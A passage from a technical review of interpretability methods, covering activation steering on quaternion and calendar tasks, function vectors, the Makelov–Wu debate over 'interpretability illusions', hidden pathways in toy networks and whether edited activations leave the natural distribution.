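In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) applied the same test to language models with seven billion parameters. They trained the models to follow a series of moves through eight states and write down the state after each move. Each state combines one of four regions with one of two phases. The region depends only on which moves have occurred, but the phase also depends on their order.

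One version of the task uses the quaternions 1, i, j and k and their negatives as states. We can think of the letter as the region and the sign as the phase. Each move multiplies the current state from the left by i, −i, j or −j. Because i·j = k and j·i = −k, starting at 1 and moving by j then i leads to k, while moving by i then j leads to −k, which is in the same region but has the opposite phase. The other version uses the eight symmetries of a square as its states.

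Just after the current phase appeared in the written trace, the researchers edited that token's activation in layer 12. They took the average activation for the same region with the opposite phase, subtracted the average for the current state, and added the difference to it within a 16-dimensional subspace that separates the phases. The printed token stayed the same, so the activation now contradicted the text.

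Suppose the text gives the state as k and the edit changes it to −k. If the next move is i, the original state leads to i·k = −j, and the edited state leads to j. A model that computes from the edited state should therefore write a positive phase next. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B followed the edited state in 80 per cent of cases with quaternions and 91 per cent with the square. After edits in a random subspace of the same dimension, or outside the phase subspace, it did so in about 2 per cent of cases.

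A push towards the positive phase would also succeed in this example, so Shih and colleagues added two controls. One, the move-swap control, keeps the edited state and changes the next move. From −k, the move i leads to j but the move j leads to −i, so the correct phase depends on the move, and a fixed push would be right for only one of them.

The conflicting-continuation control tests whether the edit simply copies the next answer across. This could happen because the prompt lists all the moves before the trace begins, so the activation at the current state might already contain that answer. The researchers therefore inserted an activation from a real run that was in the desired state but whose next phase differed from the one the current move would produce. With quaternions, Qwen followed the current move in 80 per cent of cases and the copied run's continuation in 20 per cent. With the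 square, the figures were 90 and 10 per cent.

The table gives the main results for Qwen and a second model, Mistral-7B. For the two controls, each value is the share of predictions that fit the current move and edited state minus the share that fit the alternative, so 0 means no preference.

| Test | Qwen, quaternions | Qwen, square | Mistral, quaternions | Mistral, square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
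| Follows the edited state | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Move swap | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Conflicting continuation | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The edit worked only in models trained to write out the intermediate states. Models with no extra training, and models that had practised the same sequences but written only the final answer, stayed near chance. Yet a probe could decode the phase perfectly from the edited token in every model, because the phase is written in the token itself.

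Neither control rules out the possibility that the edit left the original state in place and made later layers reverse the phase they computed from it. For the quaternions, m·(−s) = −(m·s), so changing the sign of the current state changes the sign of the next state whatever the move. The same is true of the phase in the square task. The results would therefore look the same as if the edit had changed the state itself. Editing the region could show which happened. For example, changing the state from 1 to j should leave the next phase unchanged if the move is i (i becomes k) and reverse it if the move is j (j becomes −1).

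A very simple register can have a complicated route to the output. One direction was enough to carry the edit with quaternions, and two were enough with the square. With quaternions, blocking a single attention link in layer 22 removed 94 per cent of the model's preference for the edited state. With the square, no single link accounted for more than about 24 per cent, and blocking four links together removed about 69 per cent.

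The edit also worked when Qwen wrote its own trace, though less reliably. The next phase followed the edited state in 90 per cent of cases with the square and 66 per cent with quaternions, just under the 70 per cent threshold the researchers had set in advance. The final answer followed it in 85 per cent of cases with the square and 72 per cent with quaternions. These later effects are weaker evidence than the effect on the first step, because once the model has written a changed state, it can continue from its own text.

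### Steering far beyond the natural change

Shih and colleagues then asked whether steering with function vectors, a common method, also sets a variable that the model goes on to use. A function vector is an average of the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. Adding it to the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform that task.

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B on putting verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. A correct prompt gave ten examples and a query. A shuffled prompt contained the same words but paired them wrongly, for example "dog" with "gato". Each edit changed the activation at the final token of the shuffled prompt.

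The reference edit copied in the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and at every later one. This made the right answer more probable than an alternative on all 64 test prompts. The table gives the gain in the right answer's log-probability over that alternative, as a fraction of the reference edit's gain.

| Edit at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation at one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
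| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the function vector's size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the correct and shuffled prompts' activations at that layer. The function vectors that steered successfully were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking them to natural size removed nearly all of their effect, and so did using the model's own correct activation at only that layer. So in these two cases, steering did not succeed by restoring the model's normal state at that layer.

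The direction still mattered in Llama, where none of the other large vectors helped much. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. The models performed different tasks, and the researchers had chosen settings where steering worked, so this may not be a general difference between Qwen and Llama.

The comparison with the natural change depends heavily on the layer. The researchers added the vectors at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied them appear to be in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama (if the paper numbers heads in the usual layer-first way). Information about the task may not normally reach the final token until those later layers. In that case, the correct prompt's activation at layer 7 or 8 held little task information to transfer, so a natural-sized edit there was unlikely to work. Shih and colleagues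 acknowledge that the task could be represented at another position, spread over several activations or constructed later.

Another experiment is closer to the move-swap control. The researchers kept the underlying task the same and changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the new labelling on 93 per cent of pairs and Llama on 70 per cent. The effect of steering did not reverse with the labels, although it should have if the vector had set a variable meaning "the correct answer".

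Function vectors can also look like register edits if we record only the answer. On the quaternion task, one function vector produced the intended next phase in 64 per cent of cases, not far below the register edit's 80 per cent. But at most about 13 per cent of its squared length lay in the phase subspace, so it was mostly a different edit. Later layers might still have converted it into a change of phase, which the researchers do not rule out.

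### When nobody knows the variable

The quaternion test works because the researchers know every state and every rule. In ordinary text, we often don't know which variables a model uses. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, compare activations by how the model responds to a range of later operations, without labelling the state first. They save an activation h before choosing an operation k, such as comparing two items or reversing a relation, and then record the model's probabilities for the response, σ_k(h). The distance between two activations is

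average over k of JS(σ_k(h), σ_k(h′))

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Two activations may produce the same answer to the current question and still be far apart by this measure.

They also asked whether several operations use one shared code or each have their own. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a shared code predicted the responses about as accurately as separate codes, with average distances of 0.341 and 0.343. The evidence for sharing is therefore mainly that the shared code had a shorter description (1.292 compared with 1.508, in units of information). When the researchers applied the method to 16 small transformers whose internal routes they had built themselves, it classified 14 correctly, but reported a shared code in one of the 12 that didn't have one.

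The result also depends on which operations the researchers include. On the weekday circle, two activations at the same angle but different radii might lead the model to the same day for every duration, but to different answers when it is asked how certain the day is. Researchers who included only calendar arithmetic would treat the two activations as the same state.

### From August to 14 to February

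Knowing which variable an edit changed doesn't tell us how the model uses that variable. Suppose we change the starting month from August to October, and the model's answer changes correctly for every number of months we ask it to add. The model might rotate around a circle of months, or it might add two ordinary numbers and convert the sum back into a month. Both methods give the same final answers, so we can't distinguish them from those answers alone, however many edits we make to the starting month. We need an intermediate quantity that differs between the two methods.

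Feucht and colleagues relied on such a quantity to conclude that Llama-3.1-8B adds. They first searched for subspaces in which patching one variable would change the answer as expected. For example, patching October into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the starting month, day or hour, or the amount to add, gave the expected answer in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Just after that MLP, patching the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and they could patch the result instead. This suggests that layer 18 combines the two inputs.

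The sum before conversion to a month distinguishes adding numbers from rotating around a circle of months. Three months after June and fifteen months after June are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21. A model that only rotated would not need to distinguish these. When the researchers patched activations from month questions into addition prompts, questions with the same month but different sums produced different numbers.

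Even on the month questions Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the patch produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63 per cent of the time. Llama's errors on these questions seem to arise when it converts a correct sum into a month.

Patching in the other direction also worked. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a month question tended to make Llama answer February. These patches succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours, and for months they succeeded about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly. Both kinds of patch use values from real runs but insert them into a different context.

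Llama's ordinary mistakes fit the same explanation. It correctly answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of those with a higher sum. A circle has no natural starting point, so rotation doesn't explain why questions that pass December are harder.

The evidence for weekdays is less consistent. The sums that appeared after patching were four higher than expected, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In a different experiment, the results best fit Saturday as day 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the weekdays.

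### Twenty-eight neurons and a tenfold edit

The researchers traced most of the computation in layer 18's MLP to 28 of its neurons, about 0.2 per cent. They selected neurons whose output lay largely within the subspace for the result of an addition. The table shows Llama's accuracy when they set either those neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. The calendar questions cover one full cycle, such as one to twelve months.

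| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |

These neurons do use circles, but with periods from decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar's period of 12. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360n/T degrees. Ignoring full turns, 14 is at 0 degrees for period 2, 288 degrees for period 5 and 144 degrees for period 10. Llama represents sums with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the 28 neurons fall into groups that each handle one of these periods. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points roughly towards the angle of the sum. Removing the two neurons for period 2, which separate odd from even sums, shifts probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

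To test whether later layers use these angles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts and used them to steer the calendar answers. For each chosen period, they measured the activation's distance from the centre of the circle, r_T. They then moved it to the angle of a new sum n′ and multiplied its distance by α:

(r_T cos θ, r_T sin θ) → (αr_T cos(2πn′/T), αr_T sin(2πn′/T))

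For the question "What is four months after March?", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over prompts, the edits moved probability to the intended answers. This is good evidence that the angles matter, because the probes were not trained on calendar questions. But the main experiments used α = 10, which put the edited points ten times as far from the centre as the originals. Even at that strength, the results varied widely between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "Seven months after January" but largely failed on "Three months after January".

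Feucht and colleagues suggest that the features in layer 18 may not be enough to override later computation on their own. Traces of the original sum could remain outside the edited planes and compete with the new one. The tenfold increase in radius could also activate pathways that are inactive at the natural size, so the steering experiment is weaker evidence about Llama's normal method than the patches between tasks. Replacing the rest of the activation with an average and repeating the edit at α = 1 would show whether those traces made the increase necessary.

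## Can an edit work by switching on pathways that natural inputs leave silent?

An edit can produce exactly the output a hypothesis predicts while using a pathway that has no effect in ordinary runs. Researchers have built small networks in which this happens, and it probably happens in GPT-2 Small too. This possibility is the most serious objection to off-distribution edits, because the problem can't be detected from the output.

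### Two directions that do nothing alone

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the source and target activations differ along v and later layers respond to v. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that these two properties can come from unrelated parts of v.

Suppose the amount of a direction d differs between the two prompts, but later layers ignore it. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Suppose also that later layers would respond to another direction e, at right angles to d, but that both prompts contain the same amount of it. They call this direction dormant. Patching along d changes nothing that later layers read, and patching along e adds nothing. But a researcher might patch along a mixture of the two:

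v = (d + e)/√2

The prompts differ in their amount of v only because they differ in d. The patch then adds a multiple of the whole of v, including its e part. If the next step multiplies the activation by a matrix W that ignores d (so Wd = 0), its output is

W·u_patched = W·u_A + ½(d·u_B − d·u_A)·We

The difference in d, which the network ignores, now determines how much of e the patch adds. An equal mixture of d and e gives the largest effect.

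Makelov and colleagues give an example with three hidden units. The network turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third, so it returns x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, the second is dormant and the third carries the input to the output. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the target's activation and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although this patch left the third unit unchanged and switched on the second, which is zero for every input.

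### The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had traced how the model finds it. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. This signal determines which name the heads in layers 9 to 11 copy. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads, but the earlier research found that it contributed little.

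This MLP has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix converts their activations into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, so there are many disconnected directions.

The researchers searched for useful directions with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where patching changes the output as intended. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured the percentage by which the patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 per cent produces a tie, and a larger one puts the wrong name ahead. They tested the directions on names and sentence templates not used in the search.

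| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the lead | Model gave the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

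Patching all 3,072 neurons slightly helped the model, but patching one direction among them removed nearly half the lead. The construction with d and e explains this. A patch of the whole MLP copies the source's amount of e, which is about the same as the target's, and the matrix removes its change to d. Only a patch along the mixture of d and e turns a difference in d into a change in e. The two parts of the direction in GPT-2 had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect. The match isn't perfect because the part that affects the output was not completely dormant. Patching that part alone removed 13.5 per cent of the lead.

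By contrast, the direction in the residual stream still worked without the part that the name-copying heads ignore, and patching the whole residual stream had an effect similar to patching that direction alone. Only the attention heads already known to carry the name-order signal wrote noticeably different amounts along the direction for the two name orders. DAS can therefore find directions that the model uses, but changing the output by patching a direction doesn't show whether it is one of them.

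In another test, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. They kept the real MLP's output and added to it whatever change a patch made to the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction in the random MLP that reduced the lead more than the one in the real MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, but it still receives information about their order and can write to the residual stream that later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect any MLP between two communicating components to contain such a direction, whether or not the MLP helps with the task.

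They also found this kind of effect when editing facts in GPT-2 XL. The existing method ROME changes a fact, such as the city where a landmark stands, by making a small change to an MLP's weights. In layers 20 to 35, an edit along a single direction of the MLP's activations closely matched ROME's effect. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit had almost no effect. This could explain why ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Someone who only wants to change the model's answer can ignore this problem, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

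### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard the effect as a fact about the network's geometry that an interpretability method ought to discover.

Wu and colleagues mainly argue that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. The test removes whatever part of a direction has no effect on the next matrix's output and checks whether the patch still works. In the three-unit network, the third unit is the obvious place to patch, but its direction (0, 0, 1) also has a part that doesn't affect the output. Wu and colleagues remove that part, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patch from 5 into 1 again. The output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the direction that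 everyone agrees is right.

This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Rescaled to length one, it gives an output of 5, and the direction passes the test. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse, but here it removes the failure. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because only one direction affects the output and both remaining vectors point along it. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, which supports a weaker version of Wu and colleagues' argument. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has hundreds of dimensions.

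Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The MLP patch made the model give the wrong name only 4.2 per cent of the time, whereas they often see success rates near 85 per cent in their own work, so they would have concluded that DAS had found nothing there. They point out that a patch can greatly reduce the right name's lead over the wrong one while barely changing the probabilities. For example, lowering the right name's probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent removes about half the lead.

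GPT-2 starts with a large lead for the right name, so that example doesn't describe this case. The right name is typically about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and removing 46.7 per cent of the lead in logits would lower this to between six and seven times. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, so one component that removes half the lead matters even if it rarely changes the answer. The objection still has some force against their wider claim, because a researcher who accepted only directions that usually change the answer would not have been misled by this MLP.

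The criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that such a direction may only produce one particular answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem by testing on new names and templates.

On another reading, the MLP does carry the name order. The directions (d + e)/√2 and (d − e)/√2 both vary with the order of the names and both affect the output, but their effects cancel until the patch changes one of them. Wu and colleagues similarly read the three-unit network as computing x − x + x. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, so patching alone can't show which is right. Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation in GPT-2, because it would have to be almost exact and happen in every MLP between the communicating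 heads. The random MLP is also hard to reconcile with GPT-2 having learned a pair of cancelling signals.

They acknowledge that their view depends on treating the MLP as a real unit of the model. In the three-unit network, rotating the axes makes the illusory direction look like the one that carries the signal. A similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which they consider a less natural way to divide the model.

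The two groups agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found success rates of about 70 per cent in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4 per cent in the MLP's neurons. They too conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-authored the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024. The groups disagree mainly about what a successful patch is supposed to show. The direction in the MLP can influence the answer, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, but there is little evidence that GPT-2 uses it to pass on the order of the names.

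### A unit that fires only under the edit

Makelov and colleagues' construction needs a carefully chosen direction. Grant and colleagues show that a much simpler edit, adding the difference between two averages, can also activate a hidden pathway. Their network takes an activation with four entries, h₁ to h₄. Each of its three hidden units computes a weighted sum of the entries using the weights below, adds a bias and replaces any negative result with zero.

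| Hidden unit | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural examples, which average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. The edit that should turn B into A adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

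| Example | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited examples get a positive score, but B1 reaches class A entirely through unit 3, which is silent for all four natural examples. Unit 3 subtracts h₄, and the edit makes h₄ negative, which never happens naturally. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that the network uses the direction of the edit to recognise class A, even though no natural member of class A activates unit 3.

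B2 is a less obvious case. Its edited activation is also unnatural, but it uses unit 1, just as A1 does, so comparing the active units would not reveal a problem. Unit 1 fires in B2 only because h₄ is still 0.5, a value left over from class B. If h₄ were 0, as in both natural examples of class A, the score would be 0.

Grant and colleagues point out that the edit stops working if we move the edited activation to the nearest point between the natural examples of class A. They take this as confirmation that leaving the natural region caused the effect, but the failure can't show which pathway the edit used. For both edited examples, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, which has a score of 0 and so doesn't count as class A.

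Switching off unit 3 tests this more directly. The score of the edited B1 falls from 0.5 to 0, while the scores of A1, A2 and the edited B2 stay the same. So the edit of B1 depends on a unit that class A doesn't need.

### A change that appears only in another context

A hidden pathway can also prepare a change that the researcher doesn't see. Grant and colleagues extend their network with a third class, C, and a number k that represents the context. The network now computes three scores:

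- **Class A:** unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- **Class B:** 0.25 in every case
- **Class C:** unit 3 + k − 1

The highest score wins, and class A wins ties with class B. When k is 0, the edited B1 scores 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.5 for C, so the network answers A as intended. But the active third unit has also raised the score for C by 0.5, so the context needs to add less for C to win.

| Example | Score for A | Score for C | C wins when k is above |
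|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.25 | k − 1 | 1.25 |
| A2 | 0.5 | k − 1 | 1.5 |
| B1 after the edit | 0.25 | k − 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B2 after the edit | 0.25 | k − 1 | 1.25 |

At k = 1, for example, both natural members of class A still produce the answer A, but the edited B1 produces C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, because the edit looks harmless in some contexts and alters the answer in others. A researcher who tested only values of k below 0.75 would miss it. The same edit does not cause this change in B2, so results from one example may not apply to another.

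In a language model, the context could be the rest of the prompt. An edit to the weekday plane might give the right answer to "Two days from Monday is" and a strange one when the same day appears in a story. Nobody can test every prompt, so repeated successes can make a dormant change less likely but can't rule it out.

### When an unnatural state does no harm

Many edits create unnatural states without causing any of these problems. Grant and colleagues found such states with three common editing methods, but they don't conclude that the methods' results are wrong. If the activation h + n is multiplied by a matrix W, and the unnatural part n satisfies Wn = 0, then W(h + n) = Wh, so n has no effect on the output of that step.

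The same can happen across many layers. Suppose later layers use only the sign of one number in an activation to determine whether a review is positive. The number might be 2 in short positive reviews and 5 in long ones. Copying the 2 from a short review into a long one creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the sign hasn't changed. Grant and colleagues consider this kind of divergence harmless for the claim that the number's sign affects the output.

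An unnatural activation can be harmless for one claim and misleading for another, as the three-unit network shows. An input of 5 would naturally give (5, 0, 5), but the two patches produced (1, 0, 5) and (3, 2, 1). The output weights map all three activations to 5, so both patches are harmless if the claim is only that the patched network returns 5. But if the claim is about which units carry the input, the patch that produced (3, 2, 1) is misleading, because it reached 5 through a unit that normally stays at zero. Grant and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that a change can preserve a matrix's output while altering the individual contributions that add up to it.

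Grant and colleagues' account also allows for the radius test on the weekday circle. If later layers respond only to the angle, changing the radius is harmless in the account's sense. They note that a researcher may still want to edit a part of the activation that supposedly has no effect downstream, to check whether that is true.

In that test, a change in the margin needs more checking than no change. If the margin stays the same at every radius, the later layers probably don't depend on the radius over that range, although a hidden pathway could in principle cancel a real effect. If the margin changes, either the ordinary readout depends on the radius or the edit has switched on something else.

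### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

The edits so far have been confined to flat subspaces, but researchers can also search for curved ones, which seems sensible when a representation is a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without some limit on the search, a successful edit provides almost no evidence about the model's algorithm.

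One method tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as whether the repeated name in a sentence came first, and trains a reversible function called an alignment map. The map rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the variable. The researcher then replaces those coordinates with their values from another input, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network continue. The edit succeeds if the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the version in which the map is linear.

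Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, some map makes every such edit succeed, for any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
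- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions suggest why the theorem holds. An activation identifies its input, so the map has enough information to compute the algorithm's answer. Replacing some coordinates usually creates a combination that no natural input produces, and natural data don't determine which activation that combination should become. A flexible map can therefore send it to whichever activation produces the required answer, in which case the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

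Experiments show that this happens in practice. Using sentences about two people like those given to GPT-2, Sutter and colleagues tried to fit a simple algorithm to Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, the edits succeeded 100 per cent of the time on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The maps also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. On a different task, which asks whether two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal, edits to a small random network succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

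In practice, the maps worked on new sentences but failed when the test used names absent from training. For one algorithm in the equality task, success stayed near 50 per cent even with a flexible map, probably because the map was still too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a researcher could find it with a reasonable amount of data.

The theorem does not cover linear maps, whose success rose during Pythia's training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps for that reason. Requiring a linear map also doesn't fully prevent misleading results. Makelov and colleagues got a result from a random MLP with only one direction, because their search could choose any direction that worked.

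The edits by Engels and colleagues are easier to defend than either of these cases. They fitted their linear probe to the positions of the days, not to changes in the answer, and the plane lies within the five directions of greatest variation, so activations vary across the prompts along every direction in it. This makes the mixture of d and e an unlikely explanation for the effects of their edits between weekdays. However, a unit like Grant and colleagues' unit 3 could still respond when the sweep doubles the radius.

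### Checking for a hidden pathway

Patching the whole component is the simplest check, and it gave the clearest evidence against the direction in GPT-2's MLP. If patching one direction changes the answer but patching the whole activation doesn't, the direction probably isn't how the component normally contributes. There may be other explanations, because the whole activation also carries information that could oppose the change. More importantly, this check needs a natural source activation with the desired value. It can test a move from Monday to Wednesday, but it can't test doubling the radius if no natural activation has twice the usual radius.

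For an edit to the radius, it is more useful to compare which units are active in natural and edited runs. Grant and colleagues recommend this for networks like theirs, where a silent unit is exactly zero. In many language models, neurons are rarely exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide what counts as active. One approach is to record each neuron's range over a large set of natural prompts, then count how many neurons leave their range in the edited run. Some neurons will also leave their range in new natural runs, so the count from those runs is the baseline.

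This comparison can miss abnormal combinations of individually normal activations. Liu and Chen kept every neuron in its natural range and still produced an unnatural pattern, and the edited B2 used only a unit that class A also uses. The comparison can also flag newly active neurons that have no effect on the answer. The researcher should hold the flagged neurons at their natural values and repeat the edit. If the edit's effect disappears, it depended on those neurons.

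Feucht and colleagues' tenfold steering edit on the number circles would be a good case for this test. A researcher could find neurons in later layers that leave their natural range only at this strength, and hold them at the values they take without the edit. If the steering still worked, the tenfold edit would be better evidence about Llama's ordinary method. If it failed, the neurons might belong to a hidden pathway, or they might be ordinary neurons responding to a stronger signal. Gradually increasing the strength from one to ten would help distinguish these two explanations, because a hidden pathway should have no effect until the edit is large enough to activate it.

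Researchers can check the search procedure by rerunning it after randomising the component's weights. If it still finds an equally effective direction, its original success is weak evidence of what the component learned. This check matters most when the researcher chose a direction or a map because it changes the output, and less for a radius edit in a plane fixed in advance.

Finally, the researcher can vary the context, as Shih and colleagues did when they kept the edited state and changed the next move. For the weekday circle, this means repeating each edit with different durations and wording, and with questions that don't involve arithmetic. The researcher should compare each answer with the answers to natural prompts about the same day in the same context, because a changed answer is suspicious only if those prompts don't produce it. Grant and colleagues also propose a training penalty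 that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, but they warn that smaller deviations reduce, but don't eliminate, the risk of hidden pathways.

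## Do models pull unnatural activations back, and can one detect them?

Common edits often push activations outside their natural distribution, and later layers seem to partly undo some of these edits. This makes the radius test on the weekday circle harder to interpret. If changing the radius leaves the output the same, the readout may not depend on the radius, or the layers in between may have restored it. Researchers can detect some artificial activations very reliably, but the best detection results are for whole vectors drawn at random, which are probably easier to recognise than a small deliberate edit.

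### How often do edits leave the distribution?

Grant and colleagues use two points to prove that patching coordinates can take an activation outside a disc of natural ones. The source (r, 0) and the target (0, r) both lie on the edge of a disc of radius r around (0, 0). Patching the source's first coordinate into the target gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41 per cent farther than the edge.

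That is the worst case. If activations fill the disc evenly, about 9 per cent of random pairs give a point outside it. If they lie on a thin ring, half of all random pairs give a point outside the ring, and nearly all the others give a point in the hole, which also contains no natural activations.

The general proof shows that patching always stays within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of its coordinates' values. We can build any combination by starting with an activation in the set that has the desired first value, patching in the second value from another that has it, and continuing through the remaining coordinates. If patching never leaves the set, the resulting combination must be in the set too. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only boxes aligned with the axes contain every combination.

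Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common editing methods make activations in Llama models diverge from natural ones. The first method adds the difference between two average activations, the second replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third patches a subspace found by distributed alignment search. They compared the edited activations with the natural ones that the edits were meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

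*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions are from real activations. It uses the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations (the covariance describes how much the entries vary, separately and together). In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the distance was 6.91 between reconstructions and real activations, and 2.60 between two samples of real activations. In a model with one billion parameters, these distances were 1.99 and 0.22. Replacing real activations with reconstructions in the larger model raised its loss by about 0.2.

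In one artificial setting, Grant and colleagues found that edits with greater divergence tended to work less well. They trained small networks to classify points from one cluster of classes, searched for the subspaces that determined the class, and tested those subspaces on a different cluster. Across 30 searches, the edits' divergence accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in how well they worked on the new cluster. The searches used three training objectives, so some of this relationship may be due to the objective rather than the divergence.

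### Plateaus around natural activations

The idea that models correct unnatural activations came from a theory about how they store features. Many researchers think that a language model represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A model that computes with such features would need to remove this noise, so small random changes to its activations should have little effect.

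Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this prediction on GPT-2 Small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They took an activation from early in the model, at the last token of a ten-token text, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. They called the flat region around a real activation a plateau.

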